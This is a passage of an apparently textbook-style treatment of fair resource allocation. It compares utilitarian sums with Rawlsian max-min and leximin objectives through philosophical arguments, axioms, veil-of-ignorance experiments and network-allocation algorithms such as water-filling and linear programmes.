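Even with this starting point, mutual benefit alone does not single out C. The less advantaged group gets 16 under D, which is also well above the 10 it gets under equal division. To rule out D, Rawls needs the stronger condition that nobody should be better off at the expense of people who are worse off than they are. That condition is close to the conclusion he is trying to establish. A defender of D could say that both groups share the benefits of cooperation, though not in the proportions Rawls prefers.

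Rawls had two further arguments against D. First, finding the point with the highest total utility requires comparing different people's utility, and the public may not trust those comparisons, whereas anyone can check who has the lowest income. Second, moving from C to D would require the less advantaged to accept less throughout their lives so that people who already have more can gain. He thought this would strain their willingness to cooperate more than the difference principle strains that of the better-off. He admitted that this comparison was less conclusive than the one about basic liberties.

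### What the difference principle covers

As well as confining the difference principle to primary goods and basic institutions, Rawls limited it in other ways:

- It comes after equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and assumes that both are already in place.
- It concerns people's prospects over a whole life. In its simplest form, the least advantaged are the people with the least income and wealth, whatever their level of satisfaction.
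- It does not tell parents how to treat their children or friends how to treat each other.

The difference principle concerns positions in society, not particular people. Rawls discusses an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, with three possible constitutions for India in 1800. The Indians and the British would get (100, 100) under the first, (120, 110) under the second and (115, 140) under the third. The difference principle selects the third because it has the highest minimum, 115. The Indians, who are worst off under it, could object that they would have had 120 under the second. Rawls replies that the principle compares the worst-off position under each arrangement, whoever occupies it. It does not guarantee that the people in that position could not do better under another arrangement.

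The agent who ends up worst off under max-min might have done at least as well under another option. This matters in allocation problems, where the agents are usually identifiable, because a designer should not tell that agent that every alternative would have been worse for them.

Parts of Rawls's reasoning can still apply outside political philosophy, especially when a decision is hard to reverse, the agents cannot leave, the worst outcomes are disastrous and a satisfactory minimum is achievable. Rationing water in a drought could meet all four conditions, while dividing an hour of machine time meets none of them unless someone's livelihood depends on it.

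### Harsanyi's counterexamples and Rawls's replies

In his 1975 article, Harsanyi first attacks maximin as a rule for individual choices. Someone in New York must choose between a dull local job and an excellent one in Chicago, which requires a flight. Since the plane might crash, the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death, so maximin selects the dull job however small the risk. The same reasoning would rule out ever crossing a street. Rawls later agreed that such a general rule would be irrational and said he had never proposed one. He regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for the unusual circumstances of the original position.

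The remaining examples concern fairness between people:

- Two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover. The second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Harsanyi says the difference principle would give the drug to the second patient.
- A society has some resources left over after meeting everyone's material needs. It can teach advanced mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or give a person with a severe intellectual disability training that would help only slightly. Harsanyi says the difference principle requires the second.
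- A very expensive treatment would slightly help one badly off person, but paying for it would deprive many others of higher education. The difference principle would require the treatment however many people lost out.

Rawls first replied, in a remark Harsanyi quotes in a postscript, that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi answered that his examples are easy to scale up. A health service, for instance, has to decide whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or those with the worst prospects, and its decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked what number of people could mark the boundary between two moralities.

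Harsanyi is right that the number of people cannot be what matters, but Rawls's other limits answer part of the objection. The patient with cancer has the worst health but is not necessarily the least advantaged in income and wealth, so the difference principle in its simplest form does not single them out for help. A designer who applies max-min directly to utilities cannot use this defence. If the utilities measure how well each patient's life is going, max-min gives the antibiotic to the patient with cancer, as Harsanyi says.

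In his later book, Rawls added that a fair counterexample has to respect the theory's assumptions. He thought that in a society with fair opportunities, the better-off were unlikely to gain or lose a great deal while the worst-off gained or lost very little, because competition would limit high incomes and taxes could transfer part of any large gain to the less advantaged. He may be right about economies, but an allocation program has no similar safeguards and can easily face a choice between a tiny gain for one agent and large gains for everyone else.

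Rawls also thought that the parties had no evidence on which to base probabilities, while Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using them. For example, someone who must choose between receiving $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if the candidate loses reveals whether they think the candidate's chance is above or below a half. He thought that choosing by the worst case amounts to treating it as nearly certain. Rawls's later version of the argument relies less on missing probabilities and more on how bad the worst outcomes are. For a fixed list of agents, Harsanyi's equal chances can also be read as a moral rule that gives each agent's interests the same weight, which requires no forecast.

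Both theories had trouble with the question of how much a society should save for later generations. The mathematician Frank Ramsey showed in 1928 that maximising total utility could require people to save well over half of national income. The difference principle seems to require no saving, because technical progress will make later generations richer anyway. According to Harsanyi, Rawls escaped this result only by assuming that the parties care about their descendants. To avoid Ramsey's result, Harsanyi argued that future people would gain less from extra wealth than Ramsey had assumed.

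Harsanyi did see a use for maximin as an approximation, because it depends less on detailed comparisons between people. If the best top tax rate under maximin is 50%, a utilitarian can infer that the rate should be no higher. A designer can likewise use max-min to find the most that the worst-off agent could gain, then decide how much of that gain to aim for.

### Objections to the sum

When the objective is to maximise the sum, small gains to many agents can outweigh a severe loss to one. If 1,100 agents each gain 0.1 and one agent loses 100, the total rises by 10. T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A worker is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that a huge audience is watching. With enough viewers, waiting until the match is over gives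 the higher sum. Most people think he should be rescued immediately, however many people are watching.

A utilitarian can reply that people are bad at imagining very large numbers, or that a society known to abandon trapped workers would make everyone less secure. The second reply applies when agents can see how a rule treats others and worry that they will be next, but not when the decision is secret or will never recur.

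Maximising the sum can also give everything to one agent, if that agent always gains more from a resource than the others lose by giving it up. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such an agent a "utility monster" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Agent 1 in the machine example is a mild version, because its gains never diminish. People usually gain less from each extra unit of a resource, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

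Sen's *On Economic Inequality* (1973) gives the example of a person with a disability who gets less utility than another person from the same income. Suppose the disabled person's utility from income x is √x, the other person's is 2√x, and they have 100 units of income to share. The sum is highest when the disabled person gets 20 and the other gets 80, for utilities of about 4.5 and 17.9. An equal split would give them about 7.1 and 14.1. Maximising the minimum gives the disabled person 80 and the other 20, so both have a utility of about 8.9. Maximising the sum therefore adds a lower income to the disadvantage the person already has from the disability.

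Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as malice and envy from the sum, so that a crowd's enjoyment of cruelty would not count. Rawls objected that utilitarians had traditionally counted every satisfaction, whatever its source. He suspected that the choice of which preferences to exclude rested on an unstated theory of rights. A designer can exclude such preferences, but the exclusion is a separate fairness rule that needs its own justification.

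### Objections to the minimum

Max-min can rule out large gains for many agents because of a trivial gain for the worst-off agent. With 1,000 agents, it ranks an outcome where one agent gets 1.01 and the others get 2 each above an outcome where that agent gets 1 and the others get 100 each.

Leximin extends this priority to agents further up the list. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, discusses a case in which leximin prefers gains of (6, 6, 2) to gains of (55, 5, 2). The minimums are equal, so leximin compares the second-lowest gains, and the advantage of 6 over 5 outweighs a loss of 49 for the remaining person. A designer who adopts leximin only to break ties may not intend this.

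Defenders of max-min can argue that the worst-off agent has the strongest complaint, and that it is wrong to add up the smaller complaints of others. This is more convincing when the worst-off agent has a lot at stake, as in Scanlon's example. When that agent stands to gain 0.01 and every other agent stands to lose 98, each of the others has a far larger complaint. Comparing complaints one at a time then supports max-min only if being worst-off makes even a trivial complaint decisive.

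Maximising the minimum does not always favour a few agents over many, however. In an example from Moulin, five people who share an office must choose one music programme, and each programme suits only some of them. Agents 1 to 5 get utilities of 10, 6, 6, 5 and 3 from music they like, and 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0 from music they don't. One programme suits agents 1 and 2, for a total of 18. Another suits agents 2, 3 and 5, for a total of 16. The first has the higher sum because of agent 1's strong tastes. In order from lowest to highest, the utilities are (0, 1, 1, 6, 10) and (0, 1, 3, 6, 6), so leximin selects the second, which suits three people rather than two.

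### The axioms that separate the two

The economist Peter Hammond stated the disputed idea as an axiom in *Equity, Arrow's Conditions, and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1976). *Hammond equity* applies when two outcomes differ only for two agents, and the same agent is worse off than the other in both. It requires the outcome that the worse-off agent prefers to rank at least as high as the other outcome, however much the better-off agent loses.

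Hammond equity is much stronger than the older Pigou-Dalton transfer principle. As Moulin explains, the older principle requires that a transfer never make things worse if it narrows the gap between two agents without changing their total. The sum satisfies this principle because the total stays the same. Hammond equity also covers transfers in which most of what one agent gives up is lost. It ranks (2, 3) at least as high as (1, 10), although one agent gains 1 and the other loses 7.

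Hammond equity leads to leximin when combined with two axioms from the previous section, the Pareto condition and the condition that the agents' names do not matter. We can compare (2, 3) with (1, 10) through a third outcome, (1.5, 1.8). Hammond equity ranks this outcome at least as high as (1, 10), because the agent who is worse off in both outcomes gets 0.5 more. The Pareto condition ranks (2, 3) above (1.5, 1.8), because both agents do better. So (2, 3) ranks above (1, 10). The same steps work for any two outcomes with different minimums. If a different agent is worst-off in each outcome, the condition about names lets us first swap the utilities in one of them, so that the same agent is worst-off in both.

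The table shows which axioms the two rules break when there are two agents.

| Axiom | Test | Sum | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond equity | (2, 3) should rank at least as high as (1, 10) | Breaks it: 5 is less than 11 | Satisfies it |
| Moving one agent's zero changes nothing | Add 5 to agent 1, giving (7, 3) and (6, 10) | Satisfies it: still prefers the second | Breaks it: switches from the first to the second |
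| Continuity | Compare (1 + e, 3) with (1, 10) as e shrinks to 0 | Satisfies it: always prefers the second | Breaks it: prefers the first until e is exactly 0 |

Plain max-min is continuous, but it breaks the Pareto condition instead, because it ranks (1, 3) and (1, 10) equally. Harsanyi found the break in continuity irrational in the flight example, where an arbitrarily small chance of a crash decided the choice. Between agents, the break means an arbitrarily small measurement error in the lowest utility can decide the result.

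The economists Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers took a different approach in *Leximin and Utilitarian Rules* (1978). They looked for axioms that both rules satisfy and asked what else would satisfy them. Apart from the basic conditions of the previous section, they used three main requirements:

- Agents who have the same utility in both outcomes do not affect the ranking.
- The ranking stays the same if every uᵢ becomes α + βuᵢ, with the same α and the same positive β for all agents.
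- The rule does not always side with the better-off agent when two agents disagree.

With at least three agents, only leximin and rules that rank outcomes by total utility remain. The axioms leave open how the latter break ties. This is surprising because the second requirement allows a designer to compare utility levels as well as gains and losses, which might seem to leave room for many compromises.

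Compromise rules exist, but they fail one of the requirements. For example, adding the square roots of the utilities gives some extra weight to the worse-off, but it breaks the second requirement because its ranking can reverse when everyone's utility rises by the same amount, as in Nebel's example of Ann and Bob. A designer using this kind of compromise therefore needs a zero point with a real meaning, such as no income or no service, because an arbitrary zero would make the compromise arbitrary too.

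The theorem does not establish which of the two rules is fairer. The choice between them depends on whether one accepts Hammond equity, and people's reactions to that principle vary with the sizes of the loss and the gain. Many would accept a loss of 2 for a better-off agent to give a worse-off agent a gain of 1, but far fewer would accept a loss of 1,000 for the same gain.

### What people choose behind a veil

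Harsanyi and Rawls both made claims about what a rational person would choose without knowing their own position. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested what people actually choose, and collected the results in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Their participants, mostly university students in Canada, the United States and Poland, met in groups of five. Each group discussed four principles for distributing income:

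- Make the lowest income as high as possible.
- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible while keeping every income above a floor.
- Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

The groups tried to agree unanimously on a principle. The experimenters then used that principle to select an income distribution, randomly assigned each participant to an income class, and paid them real money accordingly.

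Of 81 groups, 63 (78%) chose the highest average above a floor, ten chose the highest average with no restriction, seven chose the limit on the gap, and one chose the highest minimum. Most groups would therefore have favoured something like D in the table of arrangements A to E. Rawls argued against the kind of rule they chose when he defended the difference principle.

These results are good evidence that few people want to maximise the lowest income regardless of how much others lose. They are weaker evidence against maximising the sum of utilities, because the principles were about money. If an extra dollar matters more to someone with a low income, a person who maximises expected utility would also want protection against very low incomes. The experiments also did not reproduce the conditions under which Rawls thought it reasonable to focus on the worst case, because students risked losing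 part of an experimental payment rather than something as important as their religious freedom.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) reports five studies, with 2,508 participants in total, on how people choose a principle for an AI assistant. In the harvesting game used in the studies, four players gather wood from separate fields, some with many trees and some with few, and the assistant can help them. Participants chose between an assistant that would maximise the group's total harvest, mainly by working in the dense fields, and one that would prioritise the worst-off players. Some participants knew which field they would have and others did not.

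People who did not know their field were consistently more likely to choose help for the worst-off than people who did. Differences in attitudes to risk or politics did not adequately explain the effect. Participants behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices, and were more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

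This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because the choices were different. Weidinger and co-authors offered no option with a floor, so a participant who wanted a high total with some protection for the worst-off had to pick one of the two extremes. Their main comparison, between people who knew their position and people who didn't, also measured the effect of the veil rather than the overall popularity of max-min.

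Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance can also lead people to favour the sum. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Huang, Greene and Bazerman reported seven experiments with 6,261 participants, using dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being each person affected, which made them more likely to favour the option that did the most good overall. This exercise is essentially Harsanyi's version of the thought experiment, with the probabilities stated. The people at risk also faced similar losses, so saving the larger number would give each participant the best chance of survival.

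A designer who asks the affected agents which objective they prefer should therefore expect the wording to influence their answers. Telling people that they have an equal chance of being in each position encourages them to think about averages, while not mentioning the chances may draw their attention to the worst position. Offering only the sum and the minimum also leaves out the option that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred.

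## Solving problems with divisible resources

After choosing an objective, a designer has to find the allocation that scores best on it. This is easiest with resources that agents can receive in any amount, such as machine time, water or network bandwidth. With these resources, standard software can solve most problems exactly under either objective.

### How returns shape the answer

Under the sum objective, the next small piece of a resource should go to the agent who would gain most from it, the one with the highest *marginal utility*. With constant returns, that agent is always the same one, so agent 1 gets the whole hour in the machine example. With diminishing returns, agent 1's marginal utility falls as its share grows. In the best split, every agent who receives anything has the same marginal utility.

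When the utilities are 6√x₁, 3√x₂ and √x₃, an agent with multiplier a has marginal utility a/(2√x). The agents' marginal utilities are equal when their shares are proportional to a², or 36 : 9 : 1, which gives the earlier split of about 47, 12 and 1 minutes.

Max-min instead moves the resource towards the worst-off agent until all utilities are equal or some limit prevents further transfers. In the square-root version, the utilities are equal when the shares are proportional to 1/a², or 1 : 4 : 36, which gives the agents about 1½, 6 and 52½ minutes. Agent 3 got 40 minutes with constant returns, so diminishing returns have made the max-min split more unequal. This happens because each extra minute adds less to agent 3's utility than the one before. A designer therefore can't assume that diminishing returns will make the two objectives produce more similar splits.

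Equalising utilities is the right answer only if the equal outcome is Pareto efficient. Ogryczak (2005) proves in *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation* that an efficient equal outcome, if one exists, is the only max-min optimum. Any other optimum would give every agent at least the common level and some agent more, which contradicts efficiency. When a limit binds, for example if agent 3 could use only 15 minutes, there may be no efficient equal outcome, and max-min can have many optima.

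### Max-min as a weighted sum

Suppose each agent i has utility uᵢ and a non-negative weight λᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The weighted average λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ is never below the lowest utility, and it equals the lowest utility if the worst-off agent has all the weight. So the minimum of u₁, …, uₙ is the smallest value the weighted average can take over all choices of weights.

We can therefore treat max-min as a game. The designer chooses an allocation to make the weighted sum large, and then an opponent chooses the weights to make it small. The *minimax theorem* gives conditions under which the order of play does not matter:

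max over x of [min over λ of Σλᵢuᵢ(x)] = min over λ of [max over x of Σλᵢuᵢ(x)]

The equality holds if the utilities are continuous and concave, which rules out increasing returns, and the feasible set is convex and compact. The set is convex if every mixture of two feasible allocations is also feasible, and compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. On the right-hand side, the designer maximises an ordinary weighted sum after the opponent has chosen the weights to minimise the highest sum the designer can reach.

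In the machine example, a designer who faces fixed weights gives the hour to whichever agent has the largest of 6λ₁, 3λ₂ and λ₃. The opponent does best by making these three numbers equal, which requires weights of 1/9, 2/9 and 2/3. Each number is then 2/3, the same as the lowest utility under max-min. Other weights would let the designer do better. With equal weights, for instance, the designer could reach 2 by giving agent 1 the whole hour. (The weights match the agents' max-min shares of the hour, but that is a feature of this example and not a general rule.)

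At the optimum, the weighted average of the utilities equals the lowest utility, so every agent above the minimum has a weight of zero. When agent 3 can use only 15 minutes, the weights are (0, 0, 1), and the utilities of agents 1 and 2 don't affect the objective as long as they stay above 1/4.

The weights also measure how much the minimum would rise if an agent received some utility from elsewhere. If agent 3 received 0.09 units and the designer then redivided the hour, the common utility would rise by 2/3 of that, or 0.06. Giving agent 1 the same amount would raise it by only 0.01.

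Menahem Yaari (1981) connected Rawls's criterion with weighted sums in this way in *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*. *A fungibility theorem* shows more generally that, under a convexity condition, every Pareto-efficient choice maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. These weights depend on what is feasible, so max-min is not just utilitarianism with unusual weights. If agent 3 gained only 0.1 units per hour instead of 1, its weight would rise from 2/3 to about 0.95, even though nobody had changed their view of how much agent 3 matters.

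Knowing the weights isn't always enough to find the allocation. With weights of 1/9, 2/9 and 2/3, every split that uses the full hour has a weighted sum of 2/3, including the one that gives agent 1 everything. A solver given those weights could return that split. This problem doesn't arise with strictly diminishing returns, because there is then only one best split for positive weights.

The theorem can fail when the feasible set is not convex. If two agents each value a single indivisible item at 1, one of them gets nothing, so the minimum is 0. But for any pair of weights summing to 1, some allocation has a weighted sum of at least 1/2.

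### When the two optima coincide

If equal weights are among the opponent's best choices, every max-min optimum also maximises the sum. This often happens when agents are alike. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis describe two players who share two resources, where each player's utility is the square root of the sum of the fractions they receive. The feasible utilities satisfy u₁² + u₂² ≤ 2, and (1, 1) maximises both the minimum and the sum.

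The agents can also differ, provided that utility moves between them one for one. In the earlier network, where two flows shared a link of capacity 8, every efficient allocation fills the link and so has the same total. Bertsimas and colleagues cite a general version of this result, which is that every Pareto-efficient allocation maximises the sum when the feasible set is a *polymatroid*. Such a set limits the total utility of each group of agents, and adding an agent to a large group raises the limit by no more than adding the same agent to a smaller group within it. Bertsimas and colleagues consider this condition somewhat restrictive, and the three-flow example below violates it with just two links.

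### Linear programmes for max-min and leximin

A *linear programme* is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and commercial and free solvers can handle very large ones. The sum of linear utilities already has this form. The minimum does not, but one extra variable, t, solves the problem. For the machine example, the programme is:

- Maximise t
- subject to 6x₁ ≥ t, 3x₂ ≥ t and x₃ ≥ t
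- with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 and no negative shares.

Since t can't exceed any agent's utility, maximising t gives the highest achievable minimum, 2/3. Solvers also return a *dual value* for each constraint, which is the rate at which the objective would improve if the constraint were loosened slightly. The dual values for the three utility constraints are the opponent's weights, 1/9, 2/9 and 2/3. For costs, the designer minimises t and requires every cost to be at most t.

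Chen and Hooker point out that linear constraints can also approximate concave utilities as closely as the designer likes. The curve 6√x, for example, lies on or below each of its tangents, including the line 1.5 + 6x, which touches it where x is a quarter of an hour. The designer adds a variable for the agent's utility and requires it to lie on or below each of several tangents. This slightly overstates the utility between the points where the tangents touch the curve, but adding more tangents reduces the error. The method does not work for increasing returns, because the curve then lies above its tangents.

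Leximin takes a series of programmes. Danna, Mandal and Singh, in *A practical algorithm for balancing the max-min fairness and throughput objectives*, set out the standard procedure, which they used for traffic on computer networks:

1. Find the highest level, t, that all the agents not yet fixed can reach together.
2. Identify the agents that cannot get more than t in any optimal solution.
3. Fix those agents at t.
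4. Repeat with the remaining agents until all of them are fixed.

In the capped machine example, the first round fixes agent 3 at 1/4 and the second brings agents 1 and 2 up to 1.5.

Step 2 is the difficult part. The solver may return a first-round solution in which all three agents have exactly 1/4 and 37½ minutes are idle. Fixing everyone at 1/4 would then end the procedure with that time unused. A safe test is to solve another programme for each agent at 1/4, maximising that agent's utility while keeping the others at their guaranteed levels. Another test, which needs less computation, is to fix only the agents whose constraints have positive dual values. Any such agent must be at the minimum in every optimal solution, and at least one dual value is positive, so each round fixes at least one agent. However, this test can miss some agents that also cannot rise above the minimum.

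The number of rounds can be as large as the number of agents. In a network, this happens when many users request different, limited amounts of bandwidth and drop out one at a time as they get them. Danna and colleagues shortened the process by sorting the requests by size and using binary search to find the largest one they could satisfy before the next link filled up. On six test networks with 50 nodes and 2,450 requests each, this cut the solving time from about 2–3½ minutes to 10–60 seconds. A 100-node network still took more than half an hour, down from almost two hours.

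### Filling a network

For network traffic in which each flow follows a single fixed path, there is a method that needs no linear programme. Engineers call it *water-filling*. All flows start at zero and rise at the same speed. When a link is full, every flow that uses it stops, while the others keep rising. A computer can jump from one full link to the next:

1. For each link, divide the remaining capacity by the number of active flows that use it.
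2. Find the link with the smallest result and give each of its active flows that rate.
3. Subtract those rates from the capacity of every other link on the same flows' paths.
4. Remove the full link and its flows, and repeat until no flows are left.

If a user wants only a limited rate, the designer can add an imaginary link of that capacity to the user's path.

Two links in a row each have a capacity of 1. Flow A uses both links, flow B uses only the first and flow C uses only the second. At the start, each link's capacity is split equally between its two flows, giving each a share of 1/2. Both links fill at the same moment, so the method stops with all three flows at a rate of 1/2, for a total of 1½.

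Maximising the sum instead gives A, B and C rates of (0, 1, 1). If A's rate is a, B and C can each have 1 − a, so the total is 2 − a, which reaches its maximum of 2 when a = 0. Flow A gets nothing because each unit it carries displaces two units of other traffic, one on each link. Under max-min, the opponent compensates for this by giving A half the weight, as much as B and C together.

If the second link had a capacity of 2, the first link would still limit A and B to 1/2 each, but C would continue to 3/2 and fill the second link. Filling therefore produces the leximin allocation, whereas leaving C at 1/2 would also maximise the minimum.

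Fairness can reduce the total by much less than in this example. Danna and colleagues found that, when demand was twice the highest level the network could fully serve, max-min fairness reduced total traffic by 0.27% on Abilene, a research network with 11 nodes, and by 7.7% on Google's backbone. Neither link utilisation nor average path length explained the difference.

Filling is harder when traffic can split between paths, because a fair division of each link may not be fair overall. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Max-Min Fair Resource Allocations Quickly on Large Graphs*, give an example in which one user has a private link of capacity 1/2 and shares a link of capacity 1 with a second user. Splitting the shared link equally would give the first user 1 and the second 1/2, whereas the fair result is 3/4 each. Their adaptive method gives each path a weight and repeats the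 filling. After each round, it resets a path's weight to the fraction of the user's total rate that the path carried. In the example, the first user's total falls from 5/6 to 11/14 and then 23/30, approaching 3/4. In tests the results settled within 5 to 10 rounds, though the method has no worst-case guarantee.

### Large deployments

Google used a version of filling on B4, the private network that connects its data centres. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2013) described three years of the network's operation in *B4*. The algorithm raised each application's rate in proportion to its priority and moved traffic to the next-best path whenever a link filled up.

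In one of their examples, a mostly high-priority group of applications has 20 gigabits per second (Gbps) to send from site A to site B, and a low-priority application has 10 Gbps to send from A to C. The direct link from A to B fills when the group has been allocated 10 Gbps and the low-priority application 0.45 Gbps. The group then also sends traffic via C until the link from A to C is full, which brings the totals to 18.33 and 1.67 Gbps. Both then use a longer route through a fourth site and finish with 20 and 5 Gbps.

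Jain and colleagues reported that this was 25 times faster than a linear programme and achieved similar fairness, with at least 99% of the linear programme's bandwidth utilisation. An average run took 0.3 seconds on the network, which then had 16 sites. Links averaged 70% utilisation over long periods, compared with the usual 30–40% for such networks. That improvement came largely from central control and from applications that could tolerate temporary cuts in bandwidth, so it isn't evidence for max-min over the sum.

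Microsoft's Azure network already used a max-min allocator called SWAN, which solved a series of linear programmes. Namyar and colleagues replaced the series with a single programme, as part of a set of allocators called Soroush. They divide each flow's rate into bands that grow geometrically and give each higher band a smaller weight in the objective. This makes the objective a sum with artificial diminishing returns, steep enough that the solver fills every flow's low bands before any flow's high ones.

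In the three-flow network, for example, let the first half-unit of each flow's rate count fully and the second half-unit count with weight e. Starting from (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), reducing A's rate by a small amount lowers the weighted total by that amount, while the resulting increases in B and C add 2e times as much. If e is below 1/2, the programme keeps the max-min rates. If e is above 1/2, it switches to (0, 1, 1). It would also return (0, 1, 1) if the first band were a whole unit wide, because all three rates would then count fully. The width of the first band therefore limits how small a rate the method can protect.

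When each band's upper limit is twice the previous one, the method is designed to keep each flow between half and twice its max-min fair rate. During a month in production at Azure, it was on average 2.4 times faster than the previous allocator, and up to 5.4 times faster, with no loss of efficiency or fairness. In tests at several traffic levels, its fairness stayed within 1% of the previous allocator's.

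Speed matters for fairness here because demand keeps changing. Namyar and colleagues used five hours of Azure traffic to compare an allocator that finished within a five-minute window with one that needed two windows. The slower one was 20–60% less fair and 10–30% less efficient because it divided bandwidth according to old requests.

*GATE* (Bothra, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method from Google and two universities that runs on graphics processors. The method calculates rates that would suit each link's capacity, and for each flow it combines the rates from the links that flow uses. It increases the penalties on links that remain overfull, and it runs thousands of these small calculations in parallel. On data based on a large cloud network, the method took about 0.9 seconds to reach 95% of the optimum. It was 4 to 10 times faster than SWAN and Soroush at similar quality.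 The exact algorithm of Danna and colleagues took about 400 times as long, and its score fell by 14% because the network had changed by the time it finished.

The 95% is the average share of its fair rate that a request received. One badly served request would hardly change that average, so a designer who chose max-min to protect the worst-off should also check the lowest individual share. Bothra and colleagues also found that their method's advantage depends on the size of the network. On the 11-node Abilene network, their method took 0.10 seconds, compared with 0.03 for Soroush.

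### Failures and their symptoms

Plain max-min most often fails by wasting resources, as in the capped machine example, because giving more to agents whose weight is zero doesn't raise the minimum. Ogryczak gives the example of assigning clients to service centres when one client lives far from all of them. Max-min finds the best arrangement for that client but leaves the other assignments unoptimised, and standard software then picks one of the many tied solutions more or less at random. Symptoms include idle capacity that some agent could use, and an allocation that changes with the choice of solver or the order in which the agents are listed while the minimum stays the same.

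Leximin fixes this. A remedy that needs less computation is to solve a second programme that maximises the total while keeping everyone at or above the best minimum. In the capped machine example, this gives the agents 40, 5 and 15 minutes, for utilities of (4, 1/4, 1/4), whereas leximin gives utilities of (1.5, 1.5, 1/4). Neither allocation wastes time, but the second programme gives the whole surplus to the most productive agent.

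Some designers try to do both steps at once by maximising t plus a multiple of the total, but the multiple has to be small enough. In the original machine example, lowering everyone's utility by 1 unit would free enough time to raise agent 1's by 9, a net gain of 6 in the total. Any multiple above 1/6 therefore makes the solver give agent 1 the whole hour.

Ties cause a different problem. In the three-flow network all three flows are stuck at 1/2, but B and C can share their half of the weight in any proportion. A simplex solver, which moves between corner solutions, will give all of it to one of them. If that is B, the dual-value test fixes A and B but misses C, and the next round finds the same level again. Danna and colleagues call such rounds degenerate. With demand doubled, they made up 11% of the rounds on Google's network and 96% on one artificial network. A repeated level is a sign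 of degenerate rounds, which only add running time, provided that the procedure never fixes an agent that could still rise.

Small numerical errors can change the solution more when the feasible set has a curved boundary. Suppose three agents can have utilities of (1, 2, 4), or (1 − s², 2 + s, 3) for any s from 0 to 1, or any mixture of these. The leximin optimum is (1, 2, 4). If the solver lets agent 1's utility fall by a millionth, to 0.999999, it can choose s = 0.001 in the second round, which raises agent 2 to 2.001 but lowers agent 3 from 4 to 3. A designer can check for this problem by changing the solver's tolerance slightly and seeing whether any agent's utility changes by much more. With only linear constraints, the final error stays proportional to the tolerance, though the multiple can be large.

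Abernethy and Schapire (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, call a feasible set *stable* if arbitrarily small errors of this kind cannot make the round-by-round method fail. They prove that, for stable sets, minimising a single smooth objective, the sum of exp(−cuᵢ), approaches leximin as c grows. In the machine example, the utilities are about (0.80, 0.73, 0.62) when c is 10 and (0.68, 0.67, 0.66) when c is 100. With n agents, the two lowest utilities come within roughly (log n)/c of their leximin values, but the others can converge arbitrarily slowly, so the minimum may settle well before the rest of the allocation does.

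Methods that use a single objective also run into the limits of computer arithmetic. Namyar and colleagues considered weighting the lowest rate by 1, the next by e, the next by e² and so on. With e = 0.1 and 20 flows, the last weight is 10⁻¹⁹, too small to register beside the first in ordinary arithmetic with about 16 digits. Using bands avoids this because there are far fewer bands than flows. Bothra and colleagues had a similar problem with alpha-fairness, a family of objectives that runs from the sum to max-min. Close to max-min, the utility curves are extremely steep at first and then almost flat, which slows progress towards a solution. Bothra and colleagues therefore start from the sum and move towards max-min in steps, starting each step from the previous solution.

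## Solving problems with indivisible items

When items cannot be split, the designer chooses from a finite list of allocations. This usually makes maximising the sum simpler than it is for a divisible resource, such as an hour of machine time. Maximising the minimum becomes much harder, because the designer can no longer move a little of a resource to the worst-off agent.

Suppose agent 1 values items A, B and C at 8, 7 and 6, and agent 2 values them at 5, 4 and 3. The utilities are *additive*, which means that a bundle of items is worth the sum of its items' values. There are eight allocations:

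| Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Utilities | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | nothing | 21, 0 | 21 | 0 |
| A, B | C | 15, 3 | 18 | 3 |
| A, C | B | 14, 4 | 18 | 4 |
| B, C | A | 13, 5 | 18 | 5 |
| A | B, C | 8, 7 | 15 | 7 |
| B | A, C | 7, 8 | 15 | 7 |
| C | A, B | 6, 9 | 15 | 6 |
| nothing | A, B, C | 0, 12 | 12 | 0 |

Agent 1 values every item more than agent 2 does, so maximising the sum gives agent 1 all three. Two allocations achieve the max-min value of 7, and both have a total of 15. Leximin ranks them equally, because the utilities in order are 7 and 8 in both. The designer has to break the tie some other way, perhaps by tossing a coin.

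### Why the sum is easy and max-min is hard

With additive utilities, an item adds the same amount to an agent's utility whatever else the agent has, so the designer can consider each item separately and maximise the sum by giving it to whoever values it most. Chekuri, Kulkarni and colleagues call this case trivial in *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (2025).

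This changes if an item adds less to a large bundle than to a small one, just as a second bicycle adds less than the first. Economists call such utilities *submodular*. Maximising their sum is *NP-hard*, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, unless P = NP. A simple greedy method gets at least half of the best total, and a more sophisticated one gets about 63%, the most that a fast algorithm can guarantee.

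Max-min is NP-hard even with additive utilities and two identical agents. The proof uses the Partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with the same total. Each number becomes an item with that value for both agents. If the numbers add up to 2B, the best minimum utility is B exactly when an equal split exists. For example, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 add up to 30, and 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4 both make 15. A fast algorithm for max-min would therefore solve Partition, which is NP-complete. Maximising the sum is trivial here because every allocation has the same total utility.

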